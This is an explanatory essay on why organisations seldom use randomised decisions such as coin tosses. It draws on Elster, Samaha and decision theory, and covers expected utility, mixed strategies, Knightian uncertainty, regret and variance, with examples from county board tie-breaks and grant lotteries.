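# Why committees, courts and academic bodies avoid randomised decisions

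## What is a randomised decision, and where do organisations use one?

In a randomised decision, someone deliberately lets a chance device with known probabilities, such as a coin, a die or a drum of numbered balls, determine the outcome. A deterministic procedure, by contrast, always gives the same outcome for the same votes, scores or evidence. Committees, courts and academic bodies seldom randomise decisions, and when they do, it is mostly to break a tie. In *Taming Chance*, the political theorist Elster (1987) knew of hardly any sustained treatment of the subject between the English clergyman Thomas Gataker's 1619 treatise on lots and his own lectures.

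Suppose a university department can make one job offer, and its hiring committee agrees that Alice and Carol would both be good appointments. Nothing the members know favours either candidate. They could toss a coin, but instead they keep talking, ask for another letter of reference and take a vote. Alice and Carol come from *Get A Job* (2016), a post on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, which proposes tossing a fair coin to choose between two candidates "above the bar" and asks what is wrong with that, compared with the usual informal discussion. In psychology experiments reported in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), people who agreed that no decisive argument favoured either alternative still strongly opposed a coin toss.

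In June 2013, the board of supervisors of Prince Edward County, Virginia, used a coin toss to fill a seat on the school board, which it appoints. The Farmville Herald's *PE Coin Toss Decides Seat* (2013) reports that the eight supervisors, who govern the county, split 4–4 twice between Ellery Sedgwick and Sherry Honeycutt, then voted 7–1 to toss a coin. The county administrator flipped it, two witnesses confirmed heads, and Honeycutt got the seat. The newspaper's editorial, *PE Supervisors Should Have Used Their Heads, Not Heads Or Tails* (2013), accepted coin tosses in football but argued that a school board appointment should be based on reasons, and that the supervisors should have met again to hear both candidates.

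A year later the board split 4–4 over another seat. The Farmville Herald's *A 4-4 Tie Again* (2014) reports that this time one supervisor objected to "running the government by a coin flip", a second vote changed nothing, and the board postponed the decision for a month. The supervisors' position differed slightly from the hiring committee's, because four of them preferred one candidate and four the other, but as a body they had no reason to choose one over the other.

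### Unpredictable, arbitrary and biased decisions

The Farmville Herald's *PE Supervisors Name Dr. Gur* (2014) reports how that deadlock ended. One supervisor died shortly before the July meeting, the other seven voted as they had in June, and Peter Gur won the seat 4–3. Nobody could have forecast this, but it was not a randomised decision, because no one had chosen a chance device or could have stated the odds. Much of what happens in committees is unpredictable in the same way, since it depends on who is ill that day or who speaks last.

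An arbitrary decision is also different from a randomised one. A chair who picks Alice on a whim has no reason related to the job, but chance plays no part either, and Carol cannot say what her odds were. People confuse the two. In *Dealing With Randomness*, the economists Osterloh and Frey observe that random decisions are often seen as "irrational" or "arbitrary", whereas the kind they recommend is purposeful and follows a careful pre-selection of candidates.

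Rules can be arbitrary as well. The law professor Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, calls rules "orthogonally random" if they are unrelated to any sound ground for the decision, as when police in the New York subway search the bag of every nth passenger. Such a rule may serve the same purpose as a lottery, but it is deterministic, so anyone who knows the number and can count the queue knows whose bag will be searched next. The Prince Edward supervisors adopted a rule of this sort for their own chair. The Farmville Herald's *Chairmanship will rotate, Seniority will determine chair and vice chair* reports that, two years after a coin toss had settled a 4–4 split over the post, they changed their bylaws so that it rotates by seniority. Length of service is not obviously a much better guide to who will chair well than a coin is, but it lets everyone know the result in advance.

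A randomised decision is biased when the device or the list it draws from is faulty. Elster reports that in the American draft lottery of 1940, no serial number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws from 9,000 numbers, which would happen in a fair draw less than once in 15 × 10^40 attempts. Poor physical mixing biased the 1970 draft lottery too. In Atlantic City, the list was faulty. It held about 180,000 names for some 130,000 people of jury age, so almost 40 per cent of them had two chances of being picked for jury duty, and a defendant successfully challenged the selection in court.

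Unequal chances are acceptable when the organisers intend them and can state them. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, ordinary citizens had one chance, while orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families had two. This is a weighted lottery, a draw in which some people or options have a larger chance than others.

### Known odds and shared ignorance

Elster and Samaha distinguish two senses of randomness. A process is statistically random if it gives every outcome in a stated set the same probability or, in a weighted lottery, a probability chosen beforehand. It is epistemically random if all the outcomes are equally likely as far as an observer can tell. To someone who knows that a die is loaded but not which way, every number is equally likely, even though the die is unfair. Epistemic randomness therefore depends on what each person knows. Samaha suspects that even good randomising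 devices depend partly on ignorance, since an observer who knew enough physics and watched a die being thrown closely enough could work out odds other than one in six.

Gataker's treatise describes a lottery that needs no device. Two travellers who disagree about the road agree to follow the next bird that crosses their path. The bird has its own causes for flying left or right, but neither traveller knows them or can influence them. The danger with such a method is that one party might know or influence the outcome. Elster recalls the story in Herodotus of Darius and his rivals, who agreed that the Persian empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain spot. Darius had arranged for his horse to be with a mare there beforehand. Two rivals who want neither of them to have an advantage may accept unknown odds, provided they are equally ignorant of the outcome, but an analyst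 who wants to calculate averages needs known odds.

In either sense, a decision is random because of how it is made, and its result need not look random. Elster cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people considered twenty marbles, each given at random to one of five children. They thought that four marbles for every child was less likely than the sequence 4-4-5-4-3, when it is in fact more likely. A fair draw can therefore look rigged, and people who see only the result cannot easily judge whether the draw was fair.

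### Expected value, variance and the time of judgement

Whether Alice and Carol are "equally good" depends on what the committee measures. Suppose it counts the good papers each would publish in her first years, and Alice is certain to publish ten. Carol works on riskier problems and has an even chance of publishing sixteen or four. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. This is 10 for Alice and ½ × 16 + ½ × 4 = 10 for Carol.

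Variance measures the spread of possible results as their average squared distance from the expected value. It is zero for Alice and ½ × (16 − 10)² + ½ × (4 − 10)² = 36 for Carol. A department that cares only about the expected number of papers has no reason to prefer either candidate, but one that especially wants to avoid the four-paper result has a reason to prefer Alice.

Suppose the department tosses a fair coin to choose between Alice and Carol. It treats them equally ex ante (judged by their chances before the toss), since each has a one in two chance, but not ex post (judged by the outcome), since one gets a job and the other gets nothing. The quality of the choice can also be judged in both ways. If Carol wins and then publishes four papers, the department chose as well as it could given what it knew (assuming it did not mind the variance), but it ends up with fewer papers than Alice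 would have written.

Elster thinks people find it hard to keep the ex ante view. Equal chances may satisfy both sides before a coin toss, but afterwards the loser may protest that nobody gave her a proper hearing. He takes a harder case from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a military commander chooses his plan by dice and the plan ends in disaster. The commander may have had a good reason, since an enemy cannot predict dice, but a congressional inquiry would probably not accept his use of dice as a defence.

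### The decisions that come before the toss

Gataker described a lottery as an intentional choice to let something unintentional settle the matter, and Elster builds on this. A body first decides, for reasons, to use chance. One person can make that decision alone, a group can make it unanimously or by majority, and an agency can make it on behalf of others, as when a hospital allocates kidneys by lot. Samaha adds that someone must also determine who or what goes into the draw. Most of the reasons that seem to be missing from a lottery are applied at this stage. For example, a department that tosses a coin between Alice and Carol has already rejected everyone else on the merits.

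The 2013 meeting in Prince Edward County followed this order closely. The chairman checked with the county attorney that a motion for a coin flip would be in order after a second tie. The supervisors debated their candidates, voted twice, and flipped a coin only after a 7–1 vote to do so. The criticism afterwards was of the earlier stages, which fits Samaha's remark that one can argue with a decision to randomise but not with the output of the device. The editorial said it objected only to the board's use of a coin, not to the result. Sedgwick, who lost, blamed the four supervisors who had voted against the recommendation of a citizens' committee.

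Someone must still decide which party heads stands for. Another lottery could make that choice, but its outcomes would have to be assigned too, so at some point, Elster notes, someone simply picks. The pick is harmless with a fair coin, but it matters when one side may understand the device better. For that case, Elster adapts the rule by which one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. One party proposes the event, and the other decides what each result means. If the event has already happened and neither party knows the result, neither can rig it as Darius did.

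### Where organisations use chance

In 1987 Elster found two major uses of lots in Western societies, the military draft and jury selection. He also listed tax spot checks and the allocation of places in some schools and universities, public housing and, occasionally, kidney machines. Samaha's list of American uses, compiled two decades later, is longer. Officials draw lots for housing vouchers, charter school places and certain immigration visas, and randomly select airline passengers for extra screening and households for measuring unemployment. Many courts assign cases to judges by lot. Lots can also decide tied elections. *Control of Virginia’s State House Could Be Decided by a Coin Toss* (Morris, 2017) reported that a tie in one district might leave control of the state's House of Delegates to a random draw.

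In *Social Randomization*, the sociologist Shkurko sorts such uses by whether the lot decides who gets a good, who fills a role, or how somebody acts. Most entries on Elster's and Samaha's lists concern what people receive or must undergo. Examples of organisations letting chance choose their course of action are much harder to find. Shkurko's examples come from games, from the Naskapi of Labrador, who took their hunting direction from the cracks in a burnt caribou bone, and from proposals that no state seems to have adopted, such as elections at random dates.

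Governments once used lots more than they do now. Athens chose jurors by lot from the fifth century BC, and several Greek and Italian city-states chose officials that way. *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025) describes how Basel adopted lots late and in stages. From 1688 the city excluded a random third of its councillors from voting in elections, so that a candidate could not know whose votes were worth buying. Corruption persisted, and from 1718 the electors chose a shortlist of three and drew the winner by lot. From 1740 the shortlist had six names. Geweke and Rost compared Basel with Zurich, which kept its ordinary elections, and found that the lottery spread council seats more evenly and brought more merchants into the top posts.

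Elster draws three rough generalisations from the historical record. Lots are more common in democracies than under other governments, as Gataker had already observed, although modern democracies always prefer elections for filling offices. Lots are also more common where people can interpret the result as God's will rather than chance. Finally, societies have used lots more often to assign duties and burdens, such as jury or military service, than to distribute scarce goods.

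He is hesitant about the last of these, and with reason. Exemption from a burden is also a good, and the vouchers, school places and visas on Samaha's list suggest that the balance has shifted towards goods, at least in the United States. The pattern also doesn't seem to reflect what people prefer. *People Reject Lotteries When Assigning Losses* (Nahari, Choshen-Hillel and Shaw, 2024) reports the result in its title, and points out that earlier experiments had shown people turning to lotteries only when they had gains to allocate. States that draft by lot may have had little choice, because the army needs part of an age group and some people have to serve.

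Outside these uses, organisations mostly avoid randomised decisions, and there are several competing explanations. Chance may seem to add risk, especially the risk of a rare and serious failure. A draw gives the loser no reason for the result, and Elster believes that people dislike this enough to invent reasons where none exist. A draw also lets officials disclaim responsibility, leaving nobody accountable for the result. People may have less incentive to qualify for a post that is filled by lot. Losers may also distrust the draw itself, and the 1940 draft and the Atlantic City jury list would give them some reason to.

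## Can a coin flip ever be better than choosing the best option?

According to standard decision theory, a coin flip can never be better than choosing the best option. The theory gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and rates each option by its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Suppose the hiring committee puts the expected utility of appointing Alice at 10 and Carol at 9. Flipping a fair coin between them has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 9 = 9.5, so the committee does better by appointing Alice.

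The same holds for any coin and any two options. If a coin picks A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected utility is pU(A) + (1 − p)U(B), which equals U(A) − (1 − p)(U(A) − U(B)). If A is at least as good as B, the subtracted term cannot be negative, so the coin's expected utility is never higher than A's. The two are equal only if p is 1, in which case there is no lottery, or if U(A) = U(B). The same is true with more options, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The committee's uncertainty about how Alice and Carol will turn out doesn't change the result, since the figures 10 and 9 already include it.

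Tossing a coin is therefore harmless only when the options are tied, and even then nothing requires it. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that someone who is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between all the coins, fair or biased, that could choose between them. The theory cannot explain why people make the effort to toss a coin, or why they want a fair one. Exact ties may also be rare. Montaigne thought that some difference, however slight, always favours one option, though other philosophers disagree. The game theorist Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, found it "difficult to accept" that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, quotes the remark as a good summary of the traditional view.

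The formula also shows that the loss from flipping a coin may be small, since it is the chance of getting the worse option multiplied by the gap between the two. If Carol's figure were 9.9, a fair coin would lose only 0.05, and the time and effort of another meeting to find out which candidate is ahead might easily outweigh that. This is a reason to end the discussion, but not a reason to use chance, because appointing whoever comes first in the alphabet would end it just as quickly.

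### A funder with a complete model

A panel's uncertainty about its own rankings does not by itself justify a lottery, though people often defend lotteries on that ground. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves this for research grants. It considers a funder who sees reviewers' scores but not the true quality of the proposals. The funder knows the joint probability distribution of scores and quality, and so can work out how likely any set of true qualities is, given the scores. The funder ranks the proposals, by a fixed rule or with some element of chance, and receives a utility that depends on the ranking and the true qualities. Proposition 2.1 states that, in this setting, some deterministic rule always does at least as well as any lottery.

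The proof applies the argument about averages to one set of scores at a time. For a given set, there are finitely many possible rankings, and the funder can calculate the expected utility of each. The expected utility of a lottery over rankings is an average of these values, so it can't exceed the highest. If the funder picks a ranking with the highest expected utility for every set of scores that might arrive, the result is a deterministic rule that no lottery beats for any scores, and so none beats it on average.

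For example, suppose the funder can pay for one of two proposals, X and Y, and the model gives X a 60 per cent chance of being the better one. Funding X picks the better proposal 60 per cent of the time, and a fair coin does so 50 per cent. A lottery weighted to match the evidence, with a 60 per cent chance of funding X, picks the better proposal only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time.

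The proposition holds for any utility that depends only on the ranking and the true qualities, so it covers a funder who dislikes risk or wants a varied set of projects. It does not apply to a funder who values the lottery itself, perhaps because it seems fairer or saves reviewers' time. Goldberg and colleagues use the proposition to challenge the Swiss National Science Foundation, which has a full statistical model of its reviewers' scores but still draws lots among proposals near the funding line because the model leaves their order uncertain. Drawing lots seems to do little harm in practice. In simulations based on that model, the Swiss lottery did about as well as a deterministic choice by the model's estimates, and both did much better than a ranking by average raw scores.

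If a coin flip is ever strictly better, one of the assumptions behind these proofs must fail. Icard identifies the crucial one, which concerns how the value of a lottery changes with p. Under expected utility, the graph of value against p is a straight line, so its highest point is always at one end. Randomising can help only if the value rises above the straight line joining the two ends.

### An opponent who responds to the odds

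Suppose an inspector can guard one of two sites, and a thief will try to rob one of them. The first site holds goods worth 3 and the second, goods worth 1. The thief knows the inspector's habits, and gets everything at an unguarded site and nothing at a guarded one. If she always guards the first site, the thief goes to the second and she loses 1, whereas always guarding the second loses her 3.

Now suppose she guards the first site with probability q. Her expected loss is 3(1 − q) if the thief goes to the first site and q if he goes to the second. He chooses the site where her expected loss is larger.

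| Chance of guarding the first site | Expected loss if the thief goes to the first site | Expected loss if he goes to the second | Loss the thief can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The inspector does best when the two losses are equal. Setting 3(1 − q) = q gives q = ¾ and an expected loss of 0.75, which is less than she can guarantee with any fixed choice. Game theorists call a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities a mixed strategy. It helps here because it does more than average two fixed values: the value of guarding the first site depends on where the thief goes, which depends on her odds.

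In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Zollman explains that an equilibrium mixed strategy in such a game gives a player the highest expected result she can guarantee, whatever her opponent does. He reports that the poker player Annie Duke used this idea against Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adapted faster than she could. She switched to a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and won. This guarantee does not extend to games in general, where playing safe may harm both sides.

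The thief must know the odds but not the result of the draw. If he can see the guard's van before he chooses, he always robs the other site, and the inspector's expected loss from the ¾ policy is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. She would then do better to guard the first site every time.

He must also respond to the odds. Suppose she believes that he will go to the first site with probability 0.6 whatever she does. Her average loss is then only 0.4 if she guards that site, but still 0.75 if she uses the mixed strategy. Bayesian critics of mixed strategies have pressed this point. They hold that a rational person assigns a probability to every uncertainty and then maximises expected utility. They treat an opponent's choice like any other uncertain fact, so a player who thinks her rival slightly more likely to play rock should play paper every time.

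Whether the inspector needs a coin is also debatable. Aumann interprets mixed strategies as a description of what the players believe about each other rather than as "willful randomization". Zollman says of similar cases that the opponent must be unable to predict the action, but the player may know what she will do. In a simplified poker game that the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949, a player can bluff as well by following a fixed rule based on his hidden card as by randomising. An inspector could likewise follow a secret timetable, but it might leak, and a public body may have to publish its rules. A lottery still works when everybody knows the rule, whereas searching every nth subway passenger does not.

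An audience that wants to find fault can also act as an opponent. Icard takes up a distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. A researcher who only wants to learn whether a drug works can balance the two groups of patients by hand, using everything she knows about them. But if she has to convince a regulator, he will see her design before he decides and may look for a flaw in any allocation she made herself, so she has a reason to randomise even if she is a Bayesian.

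### Uncertainty without probabilities

Suppose a panel has one award and two candidates, and it cannot rank them or say how likely each is to be the better one. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. The result counts as 1 if the better candidate gets the award and 0 if not. One cautious rule for such cases, called maximin, is to choose the policy with the best worst case.

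A fixed choice between two candidates may leave the better one with no chance of the award. If a coin selects the first candidate with probability p, the better candidate wins with probability p or 1 − p, depending on which of the two is better. The worst case is the smaller of these numbers, which is largest when p is ½, so a fair coin guarantees the better candidate an even chance.

Goldberg and colleagues extend this reasoning to large numbers of grant proposals. They assume the funder knows only a range of possible quality for each proposal, such as the span from its lowest to its highest score. If two ranges overlap, either proposal might be better. The funder then sets each proposal's chance of a grant to maximise the expected number of truly best proposals funded under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow. In a test on Swiss scores from 2020, they removed scores until 40 per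 cent were missing and let each missing score take any value on the scale. Almost all the ranges then overlapped, and a deterministic choice of the top proposals was guaranteed to include almost none of the truly best ones. Their lottery did better at every level of missing scores, as expected of a method designed to maximise this guarantee.

They also give reasons why a funder might refuse to state probabilities. Statistical models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice, and funders seldom have a record of true quality to check them against. Review scales are arbitrary, so a proposal that scores 8 need not be twice as valuable as one that scores 4. Scores also predict later success badly. But they concede that a funder with a trustworthy model may choose deterministically from its estimates.

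Maximin can favour a coin even when people know something about the probabilities. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between flights with a short and a long connection. She knows only that the chance of a delay that would make her miss the short connection is between 20 and 70 per cent. The short connection is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, so its lowest expected utility is 0.3. To complete the example, suppose the long connection is worth 0.2 if the short one would have worked, because she will have wasted hours in an airport, and 0.9 if it would have failed. Its lowest expected utility is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. A fair coin averages the two flights' expected utilities at each possible chance of delay, which gives 0.57 at 20 per cent and 0.495 at 70 per cent. The coin's lowest value is higher than either flight's because the two flights do badly in different circumstances.

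The same can happen when people agree on the facts but not on what matters. Suppose one candidate is better at research and the other at teaching, and the panel cannot decide how to weigh the two. If it considers every weighting, either appointment could be worth 0, while a coin flip has an expected value of ½ under every weighting. Zollman gives a parallel example of a traveller torn between career and family.

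### Before or after the draw

This gain depends on when the panel considers the worst case. Before the toss, the better candidate has a one-in-two chance of being picked, whoever that is, so the worst case is worth ½. After the toss, the panel has a particular winner, and the worst case is that the other candidate was better, which is worth 0. This is true whichever way the coin lands, so the average worst case after the toss is 0, the same as a fixed choice guarantees.

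Zollman finds this troubling. His traveller prefers the coin to either flight, so she asks a friend to toss it. When she hears that the result is the short connection, her guaranteed value falls from 0.495 to 0.3. She would have preferred not to hear the result and would like to toss again, though a second toss would leave her in the same position. She may even wish she had booked the long connection, whose guaranteed value is 0.34. Standard decision theory avoids such reversals because it allows a coin toss only between equally good options, so nobody has reason to regret either result.

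In economic theory, *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) distinguishes between tossing a coin before the uncertainty resolves and tossing it afterwards. It extends Gilboa and Schmeidler's standard maximin model (1989) to cover both. People who follow the extended model are neutral towards the early toss, while people who follow the paper's own, more general model may be averse to it. Only the late toss can serve as a hedge. A hiring committee's toss seems to be the early kind, because it usually happens years before anyone could find out which candidate was better.

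Part of the difficulty is that a grant competition has no adversary like the inspector's thief. Goldberg and colleagues describe their funder as playing against an adversary who sees the lottery's odds and then picks the worst possible ranking. The thief really does respond to the inspector's odds, but the merits of the proposals are the same however the funder chooses. Imagining an adversary is a way of being cautious, and people may reasonably differ about how cautious to be. A Bayesian who could not tell the two candidates apart would give each an even chance of being the better one. A fixed choice would then also have an expected value of ½, so the coin would add nothing.

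### Limited time and memory

Icard accepts two reasons for randomising, and the simpler one is lack of time. A footballer taking a penalty cannot work out what the goalkeeper expects, but he can get an even chance of outguessing him by choosing a side at random. If a person must act now and the best plan she has found involves chance, she should follow it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought this was the only reason to randomise, and that someone willing to think harder could always find a nonrandom method that did better.

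Icard replies to Jaynes with an example of limited memory. Imagine someone who watches a coin and must keep guessing whether it lands heads 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, which are equally likely at the start. She can remember only her current guess. Her best deterministic rule is to guess 99 per cent until she sees tails and 90 per cent from then on. After 100 tosses, she is right in about 68 per cent of cases. But the 99 per cent coin also lands tails eventually, and from then on her guess is always wrong. Her accuracy falls to 57 per cent after 200 tosses and is barely better than chance by 500.

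A small amount of randomness solves most of this problem. Whenever she is guessing 90 per cent and sees heads, she switches back to 99 per cent with probability about 0.03. She is then right at least 77 per cent of the time for any number of tosses above a few dozen. Ideally she would wait for a long run of heads before changing her mind, but she cannot count. The random rule makes her wait about the right time on average. Choosing a deterministic rule at random at the start cannot match this with the same two-state memory, because after 500 tosses every such rule is close to chance.

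Icard's other example is a driver who meets 35 stop signs at empty junctions. If she drives through one, there is a 10 per cent chance that a patrol officer will fine her 20, so the expected cost is 2. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, because the wear on the car compounds. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through 3 times, at an expected cost of about 27.1. If she cannot remember what she did at earlier signs, her only deterministic rules are to stop every time, which costs about 28.1, or never to stop, which costs 70. Driving through at random one time in ten costs about 27.4, almost as little as the best plan.

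In both examples, the person acts many times and lacks the memory to follow a better rule. The argument doesn't support flipping a coin for a single decision, and a driver with a notebook wouldn't need to randomise.

### Regret

A coin may also reduce regret over a bad result. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, imagines someone choosing between two restaurants he visited years ago, who liked only one and has forgotten which. The good restaurant is worth 10 to him and the other 5, so picking either one or flipping a coin has an expected utility of 7.5. But if he chooses for himself and gets it wrong, he will regret it. Subtracting expected regret gives 7.5 − R for his own choice and 7.5 − r for the coin. If r is smaller than R, the coin is the best option in a tie, not just a permissible one.

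A coin flip could be the best option even when there is no tie. Suppose he is 51 per cent confident that restaurant A was the good one. Before counting regret, choosing A is worth 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 5 = 7.55, choosing B is worth 7.45 and flipping the coin is worth 7.5. The coin is better than A if it reduces expected regret by more than 0.05. Shao is more tentative about this case, and admits that someone who rarely feels regret should choose A.

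The argument is consistent with the result about averages, because eating a bad meal after a coin toss is a different outcome from eating one by choice, so the coin no longer mixes the original outcomes. Zollman makes the same point about people who enjoy the suspense of a toss. Once their enjoyment counts as part of the outcome, they are choosing an outcome that was not available without the coin.

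Whether r is smaller than R is a psychological question, and Shao offers three reasons to think it is. First, people feel less responsible for a result they attribute to luck. Second, they have weaker grounds for thinking "if only". Someone who picks the wrong one of two lottery numbers knows the other would have won, whereas someone who let a coin pick can only wish he had used another method, which might also have lost. Third, tossing a coin expresses and encourages a willingness to accept an option that is good enough, and research has found less regret among people with that attitude. These reasons are plausible, but they are indirect evidence about coin tosses. A person could also wish the coin had landed the other way, or blame himself for tossing it. An official who expects criticism for tossing a coin may well have more to regret than if he had chosen for himself.

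### How did you choose the coin?

Elster's point that someone must in the end simply pick what heads stands for can be turned into an objection to using a coin to break a tie. Chislenko (2016) raises this objection in *A Solution for Buridan's Ass*. The title refers to a donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. As Shao sets out the objection, whatever method settles preliminary choices, such as what heads stands for, could have settled the original tie, so the coin is unnecessary. Chislenko proposes deciding to act nonintentionally, for instance by letting one's attention drift to one of the bales and taking it.

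A person who can simply pick a coin could pick one of the tied options the same way. This objection succeeds if the coin's only purpose is to end a deadlock. Shao replies that there are independent reasons for using a coin, above all that it reduces regret, which the other methods do not. Even someone who picked the coin without much thought can feel less responsible for the option it selects.

A similar reply works for the inspector and the award panel. The inspector can use any method to choose which three in four of the marked balls stand for the first site, as long as the thief cannot see the draw. An unconscious preference for one candidate cannot affect a fair toss, but it could easily affect a panel chair who let his attention drift between the two names.

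### The ordinary committee

Few committees face an opponent like the thief. Job candidates cannot change their merits in response to the committee's odds, and a grant panel's proposals are already written when it meets. But some bodies can name someone who would exploit a predictable choice, such as the candidates who tried to buy councillors' votes in Basel, or the evaders a tax office is trying to catch. Limited memory matters little to a committee that keeps minutes, and a single appointment does not involve a long series of similar choices. Committee members also share responsibility already, so a coin has less regret to remove.

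Many committees lack probabilities they trust. A hiring committee has a few letters, an interview and perhaps a sample lecture, and it seldom checks its past predictions against what happened later. Its members may also never agree on how much weight to give teaching relative to research. If they are cautious enough to judge each option by its worst case, they have an argument for tossing a coin between Alice and Carol, provided that they and their critics judge the decision by the odds before the toss. They can then say that the better candidate, whichever it is, had an even chance of getting the job. Once the coin has picked Carol, they can guarantee no more about her than if they had picked her themselves.

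## Does choosing at random add risk?

Choosing at random adds variance of its own only when the options differ in expected value. Suppose a coin picks option A with probability p and option B otherwise. If A and B have expected values μA and μB and variances σA² and σB², the variance of the whole procedure is

pσA² + (1 − p)σB² + p(1 − p)(μA − μB)².

The first two terms are a weighted average of the risks the options already carry. The third is the risk added by choosing at random. The procedure's expected value lies between those of A and B, differing from A's by (1 − p)(μA − μB) and from B's by p(μA − μB). Averaging the squares of these differences, weighted by each option's probability, gives the third term, which is zero if the expected values are equal.

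Alice and Carol both had an expected value of ten papers, with variances of 0 and 36. A fair coin between them has a variance of 18, all of it due to Carol's riskier work. The chance of getting only four papers is 50% if the department appoints Carol, 25% if it tosses the coin, and zero if it appoints Alice, so the coin is riskier than appointing Alice. An average of two variances cannot be less than the smaller one, so by this measure a lottery is never safer than its safest option. But a department that cares about variance has a reason to prefer Alice, so for that department the candidates were never tied.

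Suppose Alice is certain to publish ten papers and a third candidate, Dan, is certain to publish six. Appointing either one carries no risk, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives the number of papers a variance of ¼ × 4² = 4. The coin toss does add risk here, but it also lowers the expected number of papers from ten to eight, so the department would have rejected it anyway.

### When nobody knows which option is better

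Committees rarely know expected values this exactly. Suppose one of two options is worth 10 and the other 0, and the committee is unsure which is which.

| Belief that A is the good option | Expected value of choosing A | Variance of choosing A | Expected value of a fair coin | Variance of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 70% | 7 | 21 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 5 | 25 |

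At 50 per cent, choosing A and tossing a coin carry the same risk, because each gives an even chance of 10 or 0. A member who would choose A but rejects the coin toss as too risky must object to something other than the risk.

At 70 per cent, A has an expected value of 7 and B of 3, and each has a variance of 21. Tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 5 and a variance of 25, because the difference between their expected values adds ¼ × 4² = 4. The coin now has a lower expected value and a higher variance than choosing A, because it ignores the committee's evidence.

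But the committee's estimate of 70 per cent may be wrong. *Randomisation as a tool for organisational decision-making* (Dushnitsky, Eggers and colleagues, 2023) reviews research in which experts tend to be more overconfident than non-experts. If the true figure is 50 per cent, a committee that picks A takes the same risk as it would by tossing a coin, but believes the risk is lower.

### One decision or a hundred

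Suppose an agency has to handle 100 similar cases in one of two ways, only one of which works, and it has no idea which. If it follows a fixed rule that treats every case the same way, it fails in all 100 or in none. The expected number of failures is 50, with a standard deviation of 50. If it tosses a separate coin for each case, the expected number is still 50, but the standard deviation is only √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. The number of failures will be between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time.

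In this example the fixed rule is the bigger gamble, because an agency that applies one untested rule everywhere is in effect placing all its bets on a single coin flip. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) make the same distinction in their advice to managers, *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*. A hundred bets largely cancel out if each is on a separate flip, but they amount to one huge bet if they are all on the same flip.

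The organisation could reduce the spread further without coins by treating exactly 50 cases one way and 50 the other. Exactly 50 would then fail, and the standard deviation would be zero. It might draw lots to assign cases to each half, so that nobody can steer a favoured case, but the reduction in spread comes from the even split. Diversification is therefore a reason for an organisation to vary its decisions, but not to do so at random.

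Time and money can often be split in the same way. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that the probabilities a voting rule assigns to the options can be read as shares of time or of a budget. The Prince Edward supervisors split time when they stopped choosing their chair by coin toss and began rotating the position.

Splitting can reduce variance even in a single decision, whereas tossing a coin between equally risky options cannot. Suppose a funder is considering two projects like Carol's, each with an independent, even chance of producing sixteen papers or four. If the funder tosses a coin to choose one, the variance is 36, the same as for either project alone. If it splits the money equally and each project then produces half as many papers, the variance falls to 18. A university can seldom divide a job this way, so a hiring committee has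 fewer ways to reduce the risk.

Drawing at random can also leave an organisation less diversified than a plan would. Dushnitsky and colleagues give the example of a body that wants to pursue three routes to a Covid vaccine so that at least one succeeds. Suppose there are nine proposals, three for each route. Each route has an even chance of working, and if it works, so does every project that uses it. Funding one project per route leaves a (½)³ = 12.5 per cent chance that all three fail. A random draw of three from the nine covers all the routes only 32 per cent of the time, so the chance that all three fail rises to about 22 per cent.

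The funder could draw one project at random within each route, which brings the figure back to 12.5 per cent. Dushnitsky and colleagues suggest grouping projects in this way but warn that the groups may become too small. If five out of seven projects in a group are going to win, the draw only decides which two lose.

### Rare failures

Variance includes good surprises as well as bad ones, but many people who distrust lotteries are worried specifically about low-probability failures, which are seriously bad outcomes that a procedure produces only rarely. Suppose each draw has a 1 per cent chance of appointing someone disastrous. Over 50 independent draws, the chance of at least one disastrous appointment is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39 per cent. An organisation that uses lotteries regularly should therefore expect to have to explain such an appointment eventually.

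The same is true of any deterministic procedure with the same failure rate. Interviews also lead to some disastrous appointments, so the relevant comparison is between the lottery's 1 per cent and the failure rate of the committee's usual method. Few committees have measured that rate.

It also matters whether failures happen separately or together. Suppose an organisation makes all 50 appointments by one fixed rule, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the rule has a hidden flaw that ruins all of them. The expected number of disasters is 0.5, the same as for the 50 draws. But the rule has a 99 per cent chance of producing no disasters and a 1 per cent chance of producing 50, whereas the draws produce three or more only about 1.4 per cent of the time. An official who most wants to avoid any disaster at all would choose the rule, but an organisation that could survive one bad appointment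 and not fifty should choose the draws.

Rabin and Bazerman, who think most risk aversion is a mistake, make an exception for losses that would ruin a person or endanger a firm's survival. If an option could lead to such a loss, the committee should reject it before considering how to choose among the rest.

### Screening before the draw

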